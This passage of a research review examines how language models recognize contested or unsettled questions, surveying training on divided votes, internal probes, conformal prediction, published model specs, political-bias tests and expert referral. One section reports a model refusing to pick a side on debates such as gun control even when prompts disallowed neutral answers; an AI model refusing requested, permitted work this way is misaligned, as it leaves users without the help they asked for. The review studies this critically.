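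Even among the missing-information tests, a model's rank on one doesn't predict its rank on another well. Claude Opus 4.7 had the worst rate on the altered exam questions but the best on the adversarial ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the five on the exam questions but had the second-highest rate on HealthBench. It also reported the highest confidence on Mitsuyama and colleagues' dilemmas. If a model's rank changes this much between tests of similar skills, its score on missing options is a poor guide to its rank on questions of equipoise. No published study seems to have given the same models both kinds of question.

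A model that almost never abstains on questions with missing options will probably also miss most questions in equipoise. Abstaining when options are missing is much weaker evidence that a model will recognize equipoise. The safety prompt reduced errors on the exam questions by telling models to abstain unless they were highly confident in an option. On a question that divides doctors, a model may be highly confident in its own preference, and the same instruction would then let it answer.

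## Methods meant to improve recognition

Most of the methods that might help a model recognize unsettled questions come from research on other problems, such as catching wrong answers to exam questions. Researchers have tested almost none of them on a mix of settled and unsettled questions, so the evidence for each is mostly indirect.

### Training on divided votes

An obvious approach is to train a model on human disagreement directly. In 2024, Senthilkumar and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on the votes in *Scruples*. They compared each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with people's votes, partly by cross-entropy. If a share $y$ of people choose an option and the model gives it probability $q$, the cross-entropy is

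$$L = -\left[\,y \ln q + (1-y)\ln(1-q)\,\right]$$

Lower scores are better. On a question that splits people 60–40, a model that assigns 98% probability to the majority's option scores 1.58, and one that assigns it 60% scores 0.67. A model that always assigns 50% to each option scores 0.693 on every question.

After training, the average loss on the dilemmas was 0.684 for Llama and 0.70 for Zephyr and Mistral. If the study used natural logarithms, as is usual, a constant 50–50 prediction would score 0.693, so Zephyr and Mistral still did slightly worse than that. GPT-4o scored 0.669 without any fine-tuning, and the much older BERT and RoBERTa also did better than the three trained models. The fit improved more on a measure that accounts for the vote counts, with the loss falling by 5% to 32%.

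Even a large improvement might not mean that a model had learned which questions divide people. In the dilemma about the amateur piano post, Mistral gave the minority verdict a 95% probability before training. Training could lower the loss by correcting that verdict or by making the model less confident about everything. Dickerson and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained models on people's coin flips.

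Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, report a more encouraging result for RoBERTa models trained to label the moral foundations and values in texts. Training with a "soft" loss, which uses the split among annotators' labels as the target instead of a single label, made the models better calibrated to human variation. The calibrated models and the annotators also varied in response to similar features of the text, such as its complexity. But a complicated text can divide annotators just because it is hard to read, and deciding which values a text expresses is different from deciding what someone ought to do.

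Prompting takes fewer resources than training, but it can miss disagreement entirely. *Bridging the Gap* asked models to predict whether each annotator judged a post offensive.

In one example from *Bridging the Gap* (2025), two of five annotators called a post offensive, but the model predicted that none of them would. Russo and colleagues matched human disagreement much more closely by varying the values a model applies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also got very good results from fine-tuning for escalation, but only when someone told the model how likely it was to be right.

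### Adding randomness

Developers normally use dropout only during training. When Kwon and colleagues applied it while models answered trolley problems, total entropy rose, mainly because mutual information rose, while expected entropy barely changed. The answers from a typical dropout version of a model were therefore about as certain as before, but they varied more from one version to another. The models' choices also moved significantly closer to people's.

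Randomness can bring a model's answers closer to people's without the model recognizing that a question is unsettled. Suppose 60% of people would swerve in one dilemma and 80% in another, while a model swerves 98% of the time in both. The model's rates differ from the human ones by 38 and 18 points. Noise that lowers its rate to 80% in both dilemmas reduces the gaps to 20 and 0 points, but the model still treats the two dilemmas alike.

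Noise would help with recognition if it changed the verdict more often on contested dilemmas than on clear cases. This is plausible, because a verdict should be easier to change when the considerations on each side are nearly equal. A researcher could test this by adding cases with an obvious answer and checking whether mutual information is higher for the real dilemmas. Until someone does, the dropout result is evidence that models are too decisive about trolley problems, but not that noise can be used to identify contested problems.

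### Reading signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers leave out. Several recent studies have extracted such information about moral questions, but none has shown that this information indicates whether a question is settled.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested whether 14 open models can identify what kind of norm applies to a case. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or so, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In some pairs the difference was moral, and in others it concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The models had to complete a sentence saying what each phrase "is a matter of". The probability of words such as "morality" separated the moral pairs from the others with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 when the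 prompt included five example sentences, and 0.88 to 0.96 when it included none.

The models usually distinguished moral wrongs from imprudence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is mainly a moral matter, while failing to fasten your own is mainly imprudent. In 84% of such comparisons, the models gave more probability to the moral words when the conduct endangered someone else.

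A model could recognize that a question is moral without recognizing that it is unsettled. A filter for moral content would flag both whether to mock a crying child and whether to help a terminally ill mother die, though only the second is unsettled. Liga and colleagues couldn't have tested this difference with the phrases in their study, because they kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators chose the intended version as the better one.

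*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer by using dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 300 dilemmas that each set two moral concerns against each other, such as care and respect for authority. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. Probes on small open models distinguished the dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy. The two concerns in each dilemma explained only part of what its probe had learned, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself".

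This conclusion is hard to accept as it stands because the dilemmas were compared with neutral sentences. A probe that detected any moral content at all could separate the two, and the unexplained part might reflect the dilemmas' plots or writing style. A better comparison would be a case in which a nurse withholds an approved painkiller out of spite, which involves the same people and concerns but has an obvious answer.

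Other probes estimate a model's opinion or the chance that its answer is correct. On public policy questions, a probe in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) identified which side the model Ministral favoured with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, even though the model's advice almost always followed the user's stated view. A probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model had stated it, with an AUROC of 0.76. Neither signal can substitute for recognizing that a question is unsettled, because a model can favour one side on student debt and still recognize that people are divided, and a probe for correctness needs questions that have correct answers.

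Nobody seems to have published a probe trained to separate contested normative questions from settled ones. A researcher could train one on existing Reddit dilemmas, labeling those with divided votes as contested and those with near-unanimous votes as settled, and then test it on legal or medical questions. If it worked only on Reddit posts, it would probably have learned which topics start arguments there. The probe would also have to beat a classifier that uses only the words in the question, since word statistics did so well on the unanswerable questions of Kamiński and colleagues.

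### Challenging an answer

Demir's agreement gate sends a legal citation to a person when two models disagree about it. Such a gate can't catch an error when every answer is the same. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied this problem with medical exam questions. Their main experiments compared eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B, rather than answers from different models. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed 746 times, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong.

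To find wrong consensus answers, the system has the model write search queries that might support a different answer, then uses them to retrieve medical documents. The model answers eight more times with those documents and an instruction to play devil's advocate. The consensus counts as changed if the new majority no longer supports the original answer.

Across three sets of exam questions, this changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. The evidence itself seems to have caused the changes. On MedQA, the devil's advocate instruction alone changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

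The gap exists but is too small to rely on. At those rates, challenging the model would change about 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong answers on MedQA and about 21 to 36 of the 646 correct ones. A doctor who reviewed only the changed answers would see roughly as many that were originally right as wrong, and she would miss most of the wrong answers. The rates also depend on the model. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned up to 28% of its correct answers and 54% of its wrong ones.

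All of these questions had a correct answer, so the study doesn't show how the method would handle an open question. There would probably be good evidence against either answer to an open question, so a changed answer might mean that the question is open or that the model was wrong at first. A second challenge, this time against the new answer, could help distinguish the two. If the model has corrected a mistake, it should keep its new answer, whereas on an open question it might switch back. A test would also need settled questions, since some models change their answer in response to any argument.

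How a group of answers reaches agreement may also be informative. When the eight answers differ, the system retrieves more evidence and asks again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, answers that were unanimous immediately were wrong 13.4% of the time, while those that took four rounds were wrong 58.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single alternative that appears among the answers in every round is a sign of genuine ambiguity. Exam questions can't confirm this, but it would be easy to check on cases where doctors disagree. The system's prompt would need changing first, because it includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which pushes the answers to agree whether or not the question is settled.

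### Looking for conflicting sources

A model may not need to judge whether a question is contested if it can find authorities that contradict each other. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that does this for ME/CFS, also known as chronic fatigue syndrome. British guidance advises against graded exercise and against cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment, but a German institute reviewed the same trial and found a short-term benefit from the therapy.

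ARCagent searches ten sources and has a list of four known conflicts, which concern exercise, the therapy, the diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease. When a question contains a phrase linked to one of them, the system checks whether the retrieved sources disagree. If they do, it instructs the model to present both positions and identify who holds each. On questions about conflicts between guidelines, ARCagent covered 92.5% of the expected points. Used alone, its underlying model, Grok-4.20, covered 87.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 90.4%.

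The questions are disputed, but the people who wrote the list did most of the recognizing. ARCagent can't discover conflicts beyond the four on the list. It can also fail to show a listed one, because it ranks passages about conflicts lower when a question contains none of the trigger phrases. A patient who describes an exercise plan in unusual words might see only one side of the dispute. Still, a list that experts maintain is easy to check and update, so it is a sensible choice for a narrow field with a few well-known disputes.

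Some contradictions are also easy to resolve. The current British guideline on ME/CFS contradicts the one it replaced, so a system that compares documents has to check which are still in force.

Many questions are unsettled because no authority addresses them, which is much harder to establish than a conflict between authorities. Two passages are enough to show a conflict, and a user can read both. Showing that no authority exists requires a search that covers every relevant source and every way of wording the point, and an empty result may only mean that the search failed.

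*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) illustrates how easily retrieval can fail. MAM-AI is a prototype assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone and searches 87 guideline documents. When a question described a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the search returned a passage that named suitable drugs. When the same question used the term "hyperemesis gravidarum", which means severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, the search returned a definition and a study exercise instead. The answer named no drugs, although the guidelines contained them.

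Ren also tested whether the search scores could be used to detect when the retrieved passages were useless. The scores separated relevant from irrelevant passages only weakly, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72, below Ren's target of at least 0.80. A loose cut-off kept 90% of the most relevant passages, but only 26% of the passages it kept were that relevant. A strict cut-off raised this share to 41% but discarded three-quarters of the most relevant passages. Ren didn't test signals from the answers, such as whether they change when the model answers the same question again, and these might work better.

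An empty search is weak evidence that a question has no settled answer. In a separate test, Ren's search put a complete and specific passage among its top three results for about 70% of questions. Suppose that guidelines settle 90 of 100 questions and that a search finds the answer to 70% of those. The search would find nothing for 27 settled questions and all 10 open ones, so only 10 of the 37 empty searches (27%) would be for open questions. Even this figure assumes that the system can tell when its search has failed.

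Guideline committees and courts could make recognition easier by stating which questions they have left open, because a system can find such a statement as it would any other passage.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone still has to choose a cut-off. Conformal prediction is a way to choose one that comes with a guarantee. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

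1. Collect $n$ questions with known answers that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Score each question by how little the model expected the correct answer, for example 1 minus the probability it gave that answer.
3. Pick the error rate $\alpha$ you can accept, and find the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

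With 99 questions and an acceptable error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the system returns every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. When the model's probabilities for two answers are split 95–5, the system returns one answer, and when they are split 55–45, it returns both. The system could then escalate every question for which it returns more than one answer.

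The returned set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. The new question's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will return larger sets.

But the guarantee is an average over all questions. The system could include the correct answer 99% of the time for vaccines and 70% for surgery, and still meet the target overall. Like entropy, the size of the set depends on the model, so it may not reflect how divided experts are.

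A tester can use questions already labelled unsettled to decide which new questions to flag as unsettled. Suppose a model scores 99 labelled questions on how unsettled each one seems. If the tester flags every new question that scores at least as high as the 10th lowest of them, the system should miss at most 10% of new unsettled questions, on average. This doesn't limit how many settled questions are wrongly flagged, so a model with useless scores could meet the target by flagging nearly everything. The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct.

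Wang and colleagues used a related method to limit the error rate on the questions their system answers. With a limit of 15%, it could answer about 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong, so answering every question would also have met the limit, but the system had too little data to prove this. With more calibration questions, it could answer 89%.

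Both methods require new questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. When Wang and colleagues pooled two sets of exam questions with different error rates, the method couldn't certify any answers. This failure is safe because the system then refers every question to a doctor. But the method gives no warning if the questions change after calibration.

Suppose the 99 unsettled questions are all about familiar controversies such as assisted dying, and nearly all score above 0.7. New and less heated questions, such as whether the toy car may enter the park, might score around 0.4. The system would miss most of these, even though its calculated miss rate is 10%. The ranking argument no longer applies, because a new score isn't equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones.

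Unsettled questions are especially likely to change in this way, because old disputes get settled and new technology raises new ones unlike any in the calibration set. Recalibrating on recent questions helps, but experts first have to notice and label them.

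## How deployed assistants handle contested questions

Users already ask chatbots about gun laws and the meaning of contracts, so the companies that sell them have to decide in advance when their models should take a position, even though researchers don't yet know how well models recognize unsettled questions. The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models leave much of this decision to the model, so both companies already rely on their models to recognize when a question is unsettled.

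### Who decides what is contested

The latest version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, dates from October 29, 2026. It rests on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that models should still be objective by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but a model shouldn't guess which one they want.

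An objective reply gives the answer to a settled question but describes the disagreement over an unsettled one, so a model has to identify which kind of question it has been asked before it can apply a default of objectivity.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It argues that if models instead obeyed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which it wants to avoid. That is a fair argument about obedience, but models still need judgment, because presenting two sides of a dispute already involves judging that both deserve a hearing.

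Examples could help show models where the line is. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who compared the new Spec with the previous one, complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. His complaint is general, but it would be especially serious for contested questions, because easy examples do little to show where the line is.

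Anthropic relies even more openly on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the company's statement of how Claude should think and behave. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic puts ethical practice ahead of ethical theory and says it wants people from many ethical traditions to find Claude's conduct "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". To do that, Claude needs to know where those traditions agree and disagree.

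According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude itself uses it to write training data. So where the text doesn't specify a boundary, one Claude model probably helps to set it for the next. The law professor Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, has criticized the lack of explanation, finding it unclear what sources Anthropic's guidelines draw on or how they rank.

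Published rules also need interpreting. When OpenAI compared its Model Spec with public opinion, participants ranked four possible replies to each prompt, and a reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so the model's ranking depends partly on which model is used.

Models also don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models with prompts written for each rule that three companies had published, and used each company's own model to judge whether its replies complied. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions. These models are old, and the judges were sometimes too literal. For example, they marked replies that explained how to perform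 CPR as violations because the rule on emergencies asked for a disclaimer and generic advice.

### Tests of even-handedness

In October 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias in ChatGPT. A model grades each reply against a rubric for faults such as expressing personal political opinions, covering an issue one-sidedly and dismissing the user's viewpoint. A news report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, points out that OpenAI never defines "bias". Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a similar objection to the rubric's other terms, including "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People with different politics disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate, so the grading model has to settle that question before it can give a score.

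Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, largely avoid this problem by comparing replies in pairs. They match topics that play similar roles on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and give a model the same request about each, for example to criticize it. One score measures whether the framing is equally favourable, and another measures how helpful the replies are.

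GPT-5.5 scored 38% for balanced framing and 76% for helpfulness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% and 73%. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point attack on Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead.

To choose these topics, a researcher only has to decide whether two things are counterparts, which is easier than deciding whether a question is settled. But the method assumes that equal treatment is right. If one of two presidents made more mistakes, an accurate model would criticize him more and lose points for it.

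The scores also don't measure whether a model recognizes that a question is unsettled. A model that argued equally well for both sides of every question, including those with a clear answer, would score very well. A reply loses helpfulness points if it presents both sides without resolving the dispute, which makes sense when the user has asked for a one-sided essay. But Phan and colleagues train a model on a similar score, and this could teach a model to stop flagging unsettled questions when users ask about them directly.

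### When Claude declined to take sides

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how models respond to arguments on 107 debates from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. The site's editors chose the topics, which range from gun control to golf. Each prompt stated two positions and told the model to pick one, and some prompts added that neutral responses were not allowed. Each model answered every question 90 times without seeing any arguments, then again with arguments from the site.

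Claude Opus 4 often refused to pick a side anyway. It did so more than 30% of the time on 19 of the 107 issues, including in 83% of its answers on gun control, 74% on reparations for slavery and 38% on abortion. The other models almost never refused. When the prompt included arguments, Opus 4's refusals almost disappeared, even if both sides had the same number of arguments.

If Opus 4 had declined because people disagree about these questions, it should have kept declining when given balanced arguments, which make the disagreement more obvious. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained the model not to give its political views, and the pattern across topics fits that explanation. Opus 4 and the other four models that answered the full set each favoured medical aid in dying at least 95% of the time. People disagree about that question too, so a model responding to disagreement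 would presumably have declined more often.

Another possible explanation for the change is that a question with no arguments attached sounds like a request for the model's own politics, while one with arguments sounds more like a request to judge a debate. A teacher who won't tell her class how she votes may still say which debate team argued better. Opus 4 could have recognized the questions as contested in both conditions, but treated taking sides as improper only when no arguments were attached.

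Either way, the refusals are poor evidence that Opus 4 recognized the question as unsettled, because they depend heavily on something irrelevant to whether it is settled. The study also included no settled questions on the same topics, such as whether a shop should be allowed to sell a handgun to a ten-year-old, so it can't show whether Opus 4 was just reacting to the subject of guns. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4, but the same doubt applies to any model that declines to discuss certain topics.

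The effect also matters for products that search the web, because a search adds other people's arguments to the prompt. Running a search first could affect both whether the assistant refuses and what answer it gives. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. Adding a single argument in favour cut this to 7%. A user would see a firm answer in both cases, with no sign that one more document would have reversed it.

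### Issues that deserve a consistent answer

Triedman and Shmatikov treat every issue in their set as a matter of opinion, but Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) do not. Their dataset, *IssueBench*, covers 212 political issues extracted from real conversations with chatbots. They argue that a model may be right to take the same negative stance every time on 25 of these, which concern crime or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. They consider most of the others contested. The dataset therefore roughly divides settled from unsettled questions, although it wasn't designed to test whether models recognize the difference.

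The team combined each issue with 1,000 requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", also taken from real users. Eight models from 2024 answered each request five times, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also classified the stance of every reply. All eight had a majority stance on at least 70% of the issues, but "neutral" counts as a stance, so having a majority stance doesn't necessarily mean that a model took a side.

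GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral on 69 issues and mostly positive or negative on 111. Even if those 111 include all 25 of the issues on crime and hateful ideology, the model took a side on at least 86 of the other 187, or 46%. This would be a minimum miss rate if all 187 were unsettled, but some clearly aren't. "Helping the homeless" was among the issues the model wrote about most positively, and few people would want an essay that weighed the case against it.

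The model seemed to make some of the right distinctions. It condemned domestic violence and was almost always neutral on the ethics of abortion. But it consistently promoted gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided.

Part of this may come from how the issues are worded. "The ethics of abortion" suggests a survey of the arguments, whereas "the use of gender-inclusive language" could be the title of a guide to using it. Wording probably doesn't explain everything, since the models also leaned clearly against the death penalty, on which even Democratic voters were about evenly split. A model asked for a blog post also hasn't been asked whether the question is settled, so a one-sided post is weaker evidence that it failed to recognize a contested question than a one-sided answer to a direct question.

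Conversations like the ones behind IssueBench are the best record of what people ask, and they include phrasings that researchers would be unlikely to invent. A company could use its own logs to count how often its assistant takes a side, and on which topics. But nobody has labelled the questions in these logs as settled or unsettled, so the counts can't give a miss rate or a false-flag rate. For example, an assistant that gives both sides in 40% of political conversations may be choosing the right 40% or choosing almost at random.

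A deployed assistant's behaviour is hard to interpret because it depends on the company's hidden instructions and on search results, as well as on the model. Researchers often test models through developer interfaces, as Triedman and Shmatikov did, which removes some of these influences but makes the results less representative of what users see. A company could get much better evidence by drawing a few hundred questions from its logs, having experts label them, and comparing the labels with the replies users received.

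### A judge asks about "landscaping"

Many unsettled questions don't sound controversial, so a model trained to be careful about politics may readily answer them. For example, Judge Kevin Newsom tested the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" by asking ChatGPT whether it includes installing an in-ground trampoline. It answered that this "can be considered part of landscaping", though other prompts produced the opposite answer.

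Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the case to explain what they call ambiguity collapse. Newsom's question depends on two assumptions, that "landscaping" has one correct reading and that a capable model can supply it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute the first, while most critics dispute the second by pointing out that chatbots are unreliable. Landscaping can mean making land more attractive, maintaining its plants or altering it in some other way, and the trampoline counts as landscaping under only some of these readings. A judge would normally compare the readings, choose one and give reasons that a higher court could reject. The chatbot chose one without mentioning the others, so its choice looked like a fact about English.

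The words "can be considered" arguably leave some room for doubt. But they omit what the other readings are and how many people would prefer them, which the judge would need to know.

People also often settle on one reading of a word, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models deserve special concern because millions of people consult the same few systems, readers tend to treat a polished reply as final, and there is no procedure for appealing it.

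Supporters of this use of models argue that models are better at approximating how most people would read a text than judges who rely on dictionaries or intuition. They also expect models to make interpretation cheaper and more consistent. A judge who can choose among dictionaries can pick the one that gives the result she wants, and a model might make that harder.

GPT-4's probabilities tracked public opinion fairly well on similar insurance disputes, which gives the first claim some support. The claim about consistency is weaker, because rewording those questions often changed the answers, so a judge could choose a prompt that favoured her view, just as she could choose a dictionary that did.

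Better models might agree more often, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that perfect agreement could make matters worse by hiding people's disagreement. This seems right for "landscaping" but not for every word. If nearly everyone would call planting a hedge landscaping, it is good for every model to give that answer too. Judge Joshua Deahl asked a chatbot whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour when it is 98°F outside. Few people would dispute the answer, and a list of competing interpretations of "harmful" would only have distracted from it.

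Both camps could accept a model that showed how people divide. If the judge learned from it that 95% of people would call something landscaping, she could rely on ordinary usage, but a figure of 55% would show her that ordinary usage doesn't settle the case. Many US courts read an ambiguous insurance term in favour of the policyholder, so an answer that leaves out the ambiguity may leave out the fact that decides the dispute.

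Content moderators face the same problem with terms like "hate speech", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system that tries to expose the ambiguity. A model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the post as borderline and sends it to the policy's writers, who can clarify the text. But as with the insurance disputes, rewording the policy might also change the verdict on clear cases.

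## Sending flagged questions to human experts

Experts have limited time, and how much of it a model wastes depends on its error rates and on how many of the questions it receives are unsettled.

### How many referrals are needed

Suppose a legal advice service receives 1,000 questions, of which 50 are unsettled. Its model flags 70% of the unsettled questions and wrongly flags 26% of the settled ones. These are roughly the rates of Jev, the most cautious model in Demir's citation test. They are only illustrative, because that test measured missing holdings, not unsettled law.

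The model finds 35 of the unsettled questions and misses 15. It also sends the experts 26% of the 950 settled questions, or 247. The experts therefore receive 282 questions, of which only about one in eight is unsettled.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was less cautious in the same test. At its rates there, it would find 62% of the unsettled questions and wrongly flag 4% of the settled ones. The table compares the two models as the share of unsettled questions varies.

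| Unsettled questions per 1,000 | Model | Found | Missed | Settled questions referred | Share of referrals that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cautious | 7 | 3 | 257 | 3% |
| 10 | Less cautious | 6 | 4 | 42 | 13% |
| 50 | Cautious | 35 | 15 | 247 | 12% |
| 50 | Less cautious | 31 | 19 | 40 | 44% |
| 200 | Cautious | 140 | 60 | 208 | 40% |
| 200 | Less cautious | 124 | 76 | 34 | 79% |

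With 50 unsettled questions, the cautious model finds four more than the other but makes 207 more unnecessary referrals, or about 50 for each extra question found. With 200 unsettled questions, that number falls to about 11. So the cautious model might suit a firm that handles difficult appeals, while the other might suit a helpline for routine enquiries. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should make this choice, rather than its vendor, because they know how much a mistake would harm them. To know which rows of the table apply to them, they would also need experts to label a sample of their own questions.

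### Finding the misses

Experts see every settled question that the model flags by mistake, so a service can count these errors and adjust its cut-off. Unsettled questions that the model fails to flag are a harder problem because nobody reviews them. The user gets a confident answer and has no reason to question it, and the service's records may not show that anything was missed.

If experts give feedback only on referred questions, a system can't learn directly from questions it should have referred but answered itself. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a system that adjusts its cut-offs as it runs but receives the correct answer only when it abstains. Such a system can still learn that it refers too many questions of some kind.

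A random audit can. The service draws some unflagged answers at random and has experts check whether the questions were unsettled. If a share $q$ of all unflagged answers concern unsettled questions, the chance that an audit of 300 finds none is $(1-q)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If the service audits 300 unflagged answers and finds none that concern unsettled questions, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all its unflagged answers do. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of answers audited.

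This is a limit on the share of unflagged answers, and the miss rate can be much higher. Suppose the service handles 10,000 questions and its experts confirm that 350 of the flagged ones are unsettled. It leaves 7,180 unflagged, so a limit of 1% allows up to about 71 misses, and the miss rate could be as high as 71/(71 + 350), or 17%. (The cautious model in the example would not pass this audit. About 2% of its unflagged answers are misses, so 300 of them would contain about six.)

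A clean audit is even less informative when unsettled questions are rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 questions are unsettled and the model finds 70, an audit of 300 has a 29% chance of finding none of the 30 misses. The same limit of 1% would then be consistent with a miss rate of about 50%. The service would have to audit thousands of answers to do much better, though it could save effort by sampling more heavily from questions the model nearly flagged and weighting the results to correct for this.

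The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every unsettled question. If she spots only 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If she overlooks the same questions as the model, the audit may find no misses, however many there are. She should judge each question before seeing the model's answer, since a confident answer could easily persuade her that the question is settled.

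### Passing questions along by confidence

Most tests of referral use a confidence score and questions with a correct answer. Fanconi and van der Schaar's system starts with a small model. If confidence in its answer is low, the question goes to a larger, more expensive model, and then to a person if the system is still too uncertain.

They first tested the step from the small model to the larger one, measuring how much accuracy they gained per unit of extra computing compared with simply switching to the larger model. The best version gained 118% more on easy school science questions and 38% more on harder ones. On two sets of medical exam questions, the four versions in which the larger model checked the small one's answers ranged from 9% less to 6% more, with standard errors of 9 to 10 points, so confidence-based routing had no clear benefit there.

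Fanconi and van der Schaar then simulated referrals over 1,000 questions from each set, using the answer key in place of a human expert's answers. The full system did better than either model alone on three of the four sets, including one of the medical ones. The models were small (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), so stronger ones may well do better. But the researchers assume that every answer is either right or wrong, which excludes unsettled questions.

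In *CascadeDebate*, Chang, Kwon and colleagues object that such systems escalate ambiguous questions too early. In their system, a group of model agents deliberates first and can resolve the ambiguity by consensus, without a person. This could save money on exam questions, but it could do harm on unsettled ones, because the agents may agree on an answer and so remove the sign of disagreement that would have sent the question to an expert.

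Rajesh and colleagues got better results from using confidence in their study of epilepsy prescriptions for children in Uganda. Their system learned from 50 patients by revising its own instructions over 15 rounds. It then combined the predictions from the five best versions of those instructions, giving a prescription high confidence when the versions agreed on it. The table shows how often the system's first choice exactly matched the treating physician's prescription in two separately collected groups of patients.

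| Group | All cases | Most confident half | Most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (332 patients, some used for training) | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| B (367 patients, none used for training) | 75% | 95% | 99% |

These figures imply that the system matched the physician in only about 50% to 55% of the less confident half, so it would send specialists the right cases. However, the cut-offs were chosen after the fact, and a clinic would have to fix them in advance and keep checking them as its patients change. Rajesh and colleagues also say that a clinician should oversee every recommendation in real use, so sorting cases by confidence would save specialists' time but not remove human review.

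A low-confidence case may be one that the system handles poorly, or one for which good specialists would prescribe different drugs. The study compared each prediction with one physician's prescription, so its results can't distinguish the two. A second specialist's opinion on the deferred cases would help to do so.

Some uncertain cases can be resolved with more evidence rather than an expert. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician. They took 50 synthetic patients and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each, which made 200 test cases. The models weren't told how much evidence remained.

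At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. With all the evidence revealed, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more evidence in half the cases. Asking for more evidence would be a problem on an unsettled question, because no further fact about the case supplies the answer and a model could keep asking when it should refer the question to a human expert.

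Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. When Qwen could also defer, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses (44%) became a correct diagnosis or a deferral, but it no longer gave 43 of the 105 correct ones (41%). Qwen seems to have become more hesitant about right and wrong answers alike. It correctly diagnosed 15 of the 63 cases on which it had abstained, but its overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed.

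Every patient in the study had a true diagnosis, so the results concern missing facts. They also don't show whether any of the models deferred at the right times, because nobody labelled the cases in which deferring would have been the best choice.

### Learning to defer

A confidence cut-off accounts only for the model's chance of being wrong, but experts make mistakes too. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train the routing rule on both the model's and the expert's errors, using past cases that both have answered.

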